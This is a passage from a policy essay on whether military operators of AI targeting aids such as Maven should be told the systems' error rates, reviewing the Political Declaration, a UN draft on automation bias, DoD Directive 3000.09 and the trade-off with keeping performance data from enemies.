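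### What official policies require

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Kahn and colleagues quote its training clause, which says that people who use or approve military AI should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". A state could meet this by giving operators error rates, but the clause does not require it to do so.

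A May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias. That provision doesn't mention error rates either, although, as in the laboratory experiments, nobody can detect excessive reliance without them. Counting how often people follow wrong advice isn't enough. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy, so an army that judged systems by this count alone might replace a good system with a worse one.

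American policy puts more weight on testing. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo realistic tests and to have displays that trained operators can readily understand. It does not require the department to give operators the test results. The directive also concerns weapons, whereas Maven mainly helps people choose targets.

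Training that omits error rates can teach operators that a system makes mistakes, but not whether it makes them in 1% of cases or 40%. Some labels may have little influence when operators can see the scene themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found that AI labels had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simple simulated battlefield scenes. Someone approving a strike from a list of coordinates has much less information.

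Armed forces have a good reason to keep performance data from an enemy. If a detector found 90% of launchers in the open but only 20% of those under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who learned this would use that netting. A single average would reveal less to the enemy, but it would also be less useful to operators judging a particular case. Even sharing the figures within the armed forces carries some risk of a leak, because Maven has roughly 80,000 users, according to a CSIS estimate.

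An armed force can keep information about a detector from an enemy without keeping it from every operator. The Defense Science Board classified its full report on Patriot but published a summary with the numbers of missiles, flights and mistaken shootings. An armed force could similarly show cleared operators how often each kind of label has proved right under current conditions, and restrict the list of conditions that defeat the detector to a smaller group.
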